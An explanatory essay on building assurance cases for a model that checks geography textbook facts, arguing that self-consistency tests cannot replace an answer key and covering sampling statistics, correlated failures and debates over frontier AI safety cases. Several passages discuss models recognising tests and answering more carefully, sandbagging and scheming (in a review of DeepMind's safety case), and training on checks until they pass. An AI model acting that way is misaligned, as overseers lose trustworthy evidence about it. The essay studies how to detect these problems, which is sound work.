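Suppose a publisher wants a model to check the factual statements in its geography textbooks. For each statement, the model writes down the probability that it is true. The publisher's software accepts the statement if the probability is at least 95%, marks it as a mistake if the probability is at most 5%, and sends everything in between to an editor. A short fragment of the case might be:

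- Claim: in this domain, at most 1% of the verdicts the model gives with high confidence are wrong.
- Scope: one version of the model, one English prompt, a separate conversation for each statement, and factual statements from the publisher's geography textbooks.
- Sub-claim 1: the error rate is at most 1% among the high-confidence verdicts from which the publisher drew its test sample. Evidence: geographers checked 300 of these verdicts, chosen at random, and found no errors.
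- Sub-claim 2: the statements in future textbooks are similar to those in the sample. Evidence: a comparison of their topics and difficulty.
- Sub-claim 3: the model works in the same way in use as it did in the test. Evidence: the software's settings and logs.
- Further evidence: the model gave opposite verdicts on 3,000 statements and their negations, without a single contradiction.

The three sub-claims together support the claim without the consistency result. A publisher who wanted to avoid paying the geographers could try to use that result in place of sub-claim 1. The argument would then have to infer that the model is rarely wrong from the fact that it rarely contradicts itself, and consistency results can't justify that inference.

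The missing warrant can be stated exactly. Let c be the share of statements on which the model contradicts itself, e the share on which its verdict is wrong, and d the share of those wrong verdicts that come with a contradiction. Every wrong verdict that comes with a contradiction belongs to a contradictory pair, so e × d can't exceed c, and

e ≤ c/d.

Finding no inconsistencies in 3,000 pairs limits c to about 0.1%, as calculated below. The limit on the error rate then depends only on d.

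| Share of wrong verdicts that come with a contradiction | Highest possible error rate if c is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 0% | 100% |

The publisher would therefore have to show that at least one in ten of the model's errors comes with a contradiction. To find this out, the publisher needs a collection of the model's errors, which requires an answer key. The publisher also can't safely use the figure from a different model. A model that passes 3,000 pairs in a row makes few errors that produce contradictions, so any errors it does make are probably consistent.

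### How many tests are enough?

If a failure occurs at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence after a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a model shows no contradictions in 3,000 independent pairs, the upper limit on its contradiction rate is 0.10%. This puts no limit on its error rate, and testing more pairs wouldn't change that. If the model makes no errors on 300 randomly drawn anchor claims, whose answers have been checked, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.99%, but only for the population from which the publisher drew the claims.

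A 95% confidence level means that if the true error rate were 1% or more, a clean result on 300 claims would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the error rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the publisher knew about the model beforehand.

A zero-error test also fails many good models. A model with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 claims without an error. The publisher can instead plan a larger test that allows some errors. One error in 473 claims, or two in 628, still supports the 1% limit at 95% confidence. The publisher has to choose the size in advance, because adding claims until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

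The formula assumes independent tests. If the 3,000 pairs consist of 20 questions about each of 150 cities, and the model tends to be reliable on either all or none of the questions about a city, the test provides little more evidence than 150 independent pairs would. The limit on the contradiction rate would then be about 2%.

A model can also meet an overall error limit while being wrong about every statement of a particular kind. Suppose that popular falsehoods, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, make up 0.5% of the statements. A model that accepted all of them could still satisfy the 1% claim, and a sample of 300 statements would contain only one or two of them. If these errors matter more than others, the publisher needs a separate claim about them, with its own sample.

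This method becomes impractical for very low error rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. Running several separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because experiments can't show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

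### Programs that failed together

Some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software without knowing the correct outputs in advance. Two teams would write the same program separately, and the engineers would treat any output both programs agreed on as correct. A related proposal was to run several versions in service and use the majority output. Both proposals assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

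*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

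Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. There were 1,255 such shared failures, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

Some of the shared failures came from programmers making the same mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

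The experiment counted cases where programs failed on the same input. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input, so two programs could both fail and still give different outputs. But if the output is a single true-or-false verdict, two wrong answers always agree.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points, although the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, there were 81 in which both programs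 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. About 32% of the possible trios failed, on an average of roughly 416 inputs, because two or more members shared a mistake.

A model's answers to a claim and its negation are less independent than these programs were, because the same network produces both. If 27 people writing programs separately share mistakes ten times as often as chance predicts, an assurance case can't simply assume that two answers from one model err independently.

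### Eight defeaters

The publisher's case faces at least eight specific doubts. Some threaten only the argument from consistency, while others threaten the anchor as well.

The model may be wrong about both a statement and its negation. The publisher can measure how often this happens by collecting errors that its geographers have found and asking the model about the negated statements. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found such consistent errors in finance, which suggests that the doubt is justified. Unless the publisher's own results are much better, sub-claim 1 has to rest on checked answers.

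Common opinion is a likely source of such errors. The publisher can test for it with a separate sample of popular falsehoods and unpopular truths from geography, with known answers. Experiments haven't yet settled how strongly a claim's frequency influences verdicts, but the publisher only needs to know how often the model errs. The cause matters if the publisher wants to extend the result to new topics, where popular mistakes may be more common. Llama 3.1 models fell well short of 99% accuracy when Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested them on common misconceptions, although newer models may do better.

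Training on the check can make a pass nearly uninformative, and so can choosing a version of the model because it passes. The Alignment Forum writer nostalgebraist raises this problem about Claude 4, because Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions saved during training and used the results to guide the training. If a developer continues until enough tests pass, the released version passes them by construction. Suppose that 20 saved versions each have an error rate of 1.5% and that their errors are independent. Each version has about a 1% chance of judging 300 anchor claims without an error, but the chance that at least one does is about 19%.

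The remedy is to test the chosen version on claims the developer has never seen, and to include checks of a different kind from those used in training. A publisher can do this for its own anchor. But it usually can't find out whether the developer trained the model on negation pairs, so this doubt about the 3,000 pairs will probably remain.

A model might also recognise a test and answer more carefully than it does in ordinary use. For textbook statements, the publisher can mix the anchor claims into the normal stream of work, in the same format, and check whether the model's answers change. This is much harder for tests of dangerous behaviour. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the abilities needed to scheme, or secretly work against their developers.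 They objected that DeepMind had not proved that the models weren't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

A model may answer consistently only because its earlier answers are in the same conversation. A test for this would put the same pairs to the model in separate conversations and in a shared one. Li and colleagues found no difference for Jev, but models that write their answers may behave differently. The publisher's logs should show that the software starts a new conversation each time. If the software checks a whole chapter in one conversation, the anchor test has to do the same.

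The evidence may come from a different readout than the stated probabilities that the publisher's software uses. This is one of the easiest doubts to remove, because the publisher only has to test those probabilities. If nobody does, the doubt is serious, as the large gap between Qwen3.8-27B's two readouts shows.

Abstentions can hide hard cases. If the model refuses to answer one of the questions in 150 of the 3,000 pairs and the publisher drops those pairs, the 0% contradiction rate covers only the remaining 2,850. Counting every dropped pair as a contradiction would raise the rate to 5%. The publisher should report both figures, along with the share of statements that receive a high-confidence verdict. A model that is confident about only the easiest third of a textbook may satisfy the claim while saving the editors little work.

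The geographers can abstain too. If they can't agree on 5% of the sampled statements and leave them out, the 1% limit applies only to the statements they could settle, which are probably easier for the model as well.

Finally, future claims may differ from the ones tested. A model that does well on rivers and capitals may do badly on a new chapter about water rights. Drawing the anchor at random from the material the publisher will submit removes this doubt for that material, and a smaller random check of each new book can show whether accuracy has changed. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found moderate support for the narrow claim that the models did poorly on the tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support for the claim that they lacked these abilities in real use.

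*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The publisher's case covers one version of the model, so it lapses when the model changes.

### When nobody has the answers

How an assurance case can proceed without an existing answer key depends on why the answers are missing. If they arrive late, as in forecasting, the case can use last year's questions as its anchor, but it then needs a reason to think that next year's will be similar. If each answer is expensive to find, as when checking a claim takes a laboratory experiment, even a small anchor helps a little. A model that makes no errors on 30 claims could still have an error rate as high as about 10%.

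Other subjects may have no agreed answers. Lee and colleagues discuss an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Without a stable answer key, developers often compare a system with existing practice and argue that it does no worse. This argument can be useful, but it is weaker than a measured error rate because usually nobody has established how good the existing practice is. If human evaluators and the model both favour well-written bids over good ones, their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

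The publisher could also use an anchor from a neighbouring subject, for example by measuring the model's errors on physical geography and arguing that its verdicts on disputed population estimates are equally reliable. This is another substitution step, and its warrant is that the error rate carries over from one subject to the other. The publisher can test that on subjects with known answers, but not on disputed population estimates. The warrant becomes less convincing the more the subjects differ in how much people write about them and how often what they write is wrong.

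Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction about assurance cases in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They ask whether the parts of a case fit together and, separately, whether evidence and facts "tether" it to the world. They also warn that documents written by AI can look coherent without anyone understanding them. A case that a model helped to write could therefore be coherent but poorly supported by evidence, as the model's verdicts can be.

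Without an anchor or a convincing substitute, an assurance case should make a smaller claim, such as "The model contradicts itself on at most 0.1% of these pairs." That may be true and worth knowing, but it isn't a claim about reliability.

### How much confidence can a case give?

A cautious way to estimate the total doubt about an argument is to add the probabilities that each part is wrong. If the publisher tested all eight defeaters and still gave each a 2% chance of being true, the total doubt could be as high as 16%, leaving at least 84% confidence in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied this method to a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks, and found that they needed 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the fragment.

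Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. In a study that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Even the creators of the method say its absolute figures mean little, and recommend using it to compare arguments or find weak points.

A comparison does show why more consistency checks add so little. After one piece of evidence, E₁, a second piece, E₂, multiplies the probability of a claim C by

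P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁).

Suppose the publisher is 60% confident in its claim after the model passes the negation checks. It then runs paraphrase checks, which the model has a 98% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 93% chance if it is false. The overall chance of a pass is 96%, so a pass raises the publisher's confidence to only about 61% (0.60 × 0.98/0.96). Now suppose the publisher tests 300 anchor claims instead, and the chance of a clean result is 50% if the publisher's claim is true and 1% if it is false. A clean result raises its confidence from 60% to almost 99%.

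The large number of consistency tests can make it easy to overlook how little evidence they add. The reviewers of DeepMind's case noticed a similar problem with the stealth tests, which were less independent than one would expect from their number. The reviewers chose not to publish numerical scores, partly because the evidence overlapped and partly because the main disagreement was about what the tests measured.

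Good records make it harder for authors to hide such weaknesses. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who raised it, where it applies, what risk remains and which events should reopen it. They warn that poor documentation lets authors game an audit and project false confidence. The publisher's records, for example, should keep the doubt about training on negation pairs open until the developer discloses how it trained the model.

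### Doubts about safety cases for frontier AI

The most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, need safety cases that address much larger harms than mistakes in textbooks, and experts disagree about whether such cases are worthwhile. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, argue that they can help show decision-makers that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge an older criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

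Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object to the way AI researchers have adopted the method. They argue that too much of this work consists of looking for faults in a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests of the finished product are only one part of the argument that they are safe. Without that history, a case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision somebody has already made. By this standard, the publisher's fragment is incomplete too, since it contains nothing about how the developer built the model.

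In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt wants companies to concentrate on risk reports, which would collect the strongest evidence for and against danger. Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case makes researchers defend a model, and that a company without a good case would very likely go ahead anyway. The main objection is that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, failing to show that a model is safe sounds like a reason to stop, but finding no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

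The two approaches may be converging. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from an AI developer describes a report whose reviewers disputed some details but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low. The developer has committed to similar risk reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

Writing a case can also reveal what nobody has worked on yet. An expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* says that thinking about how to write a comprehensive case led them to believe developers will need a diverse group of AI models whose faults are not correlated. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that such a group will be difficult to assemble, since programs written by different companies' models often failed on the same inputs.

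Greenblatt's worry about motivated authors applies to consistency evidence, because a clean score on 3,000 pairs is easy to get and looks more impressive than a clean score on 300 checked claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend giving other people, including outsiders, the explicit job of finding flaws in a case. In the publisher's case, these reviewers could start by asking what each consistency result would look like if the claim were false.

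### What consistency checks can do in a case

Consistency checks can refute a claim of reliability without an answer key. Suppose the model gives high-confidence verdicts on 1,000 statements and their negations and contradicts itself on 30 pairs. Then at least 30 of the 2,000 verdicts (1.5%) are wrong. At 95% confidence, the underlying contradiction rate is at least 2.1%, so the error rate over statements and negations is at least about 1.05%, above the permitted 1%.

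This refutes a claim that covers negated statements. If the claim covers only the textbooks' original wording, the model might have made all its errors on the negations, perhaps by overlooking the word "not". The publisher would then have to check the 30 pairs, which is still much less work than checking 1,000.

The checks can also detect when an update makes a model worse. The publisher can rerun the same 3,000 pairs overnight, without geographers. If the number of contradictions rises from 6 to 30, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, and the publisher can return to the old version or stop using the model until somebody finds the cause. An unchanged score is less informative, because an update could introduce mistakes that the model makes consistently. The publisher therefore still needs a fresh sample of anchor claims before the case can cover the new version.

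In daily use, consistency checks can flag doubtful answers for a person to review. Suppose that 2% of the model's high-confidence verdicts are wrong, and that the checks find contradictions in 40% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 such verdicts, the editors would receive 374, 80 of them wrong. A flagged verdict would be about 17 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But the 9,626 unflagged verdicts would still include 120 errors, or about 1.2%, so the filter alone wouldn't meet the 1% limit.

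The case also has to cover the model, the check and the editors together, because the publisher relies on all three once it uses the filter. Editors can miss errors too, especially when they are short of time or have learned to trust the model, so the publisher should test the editors' corrections separately. It should draw its 300 anchor claims from the unflagged verdicts, since nobody will look at those again before the book is printed.
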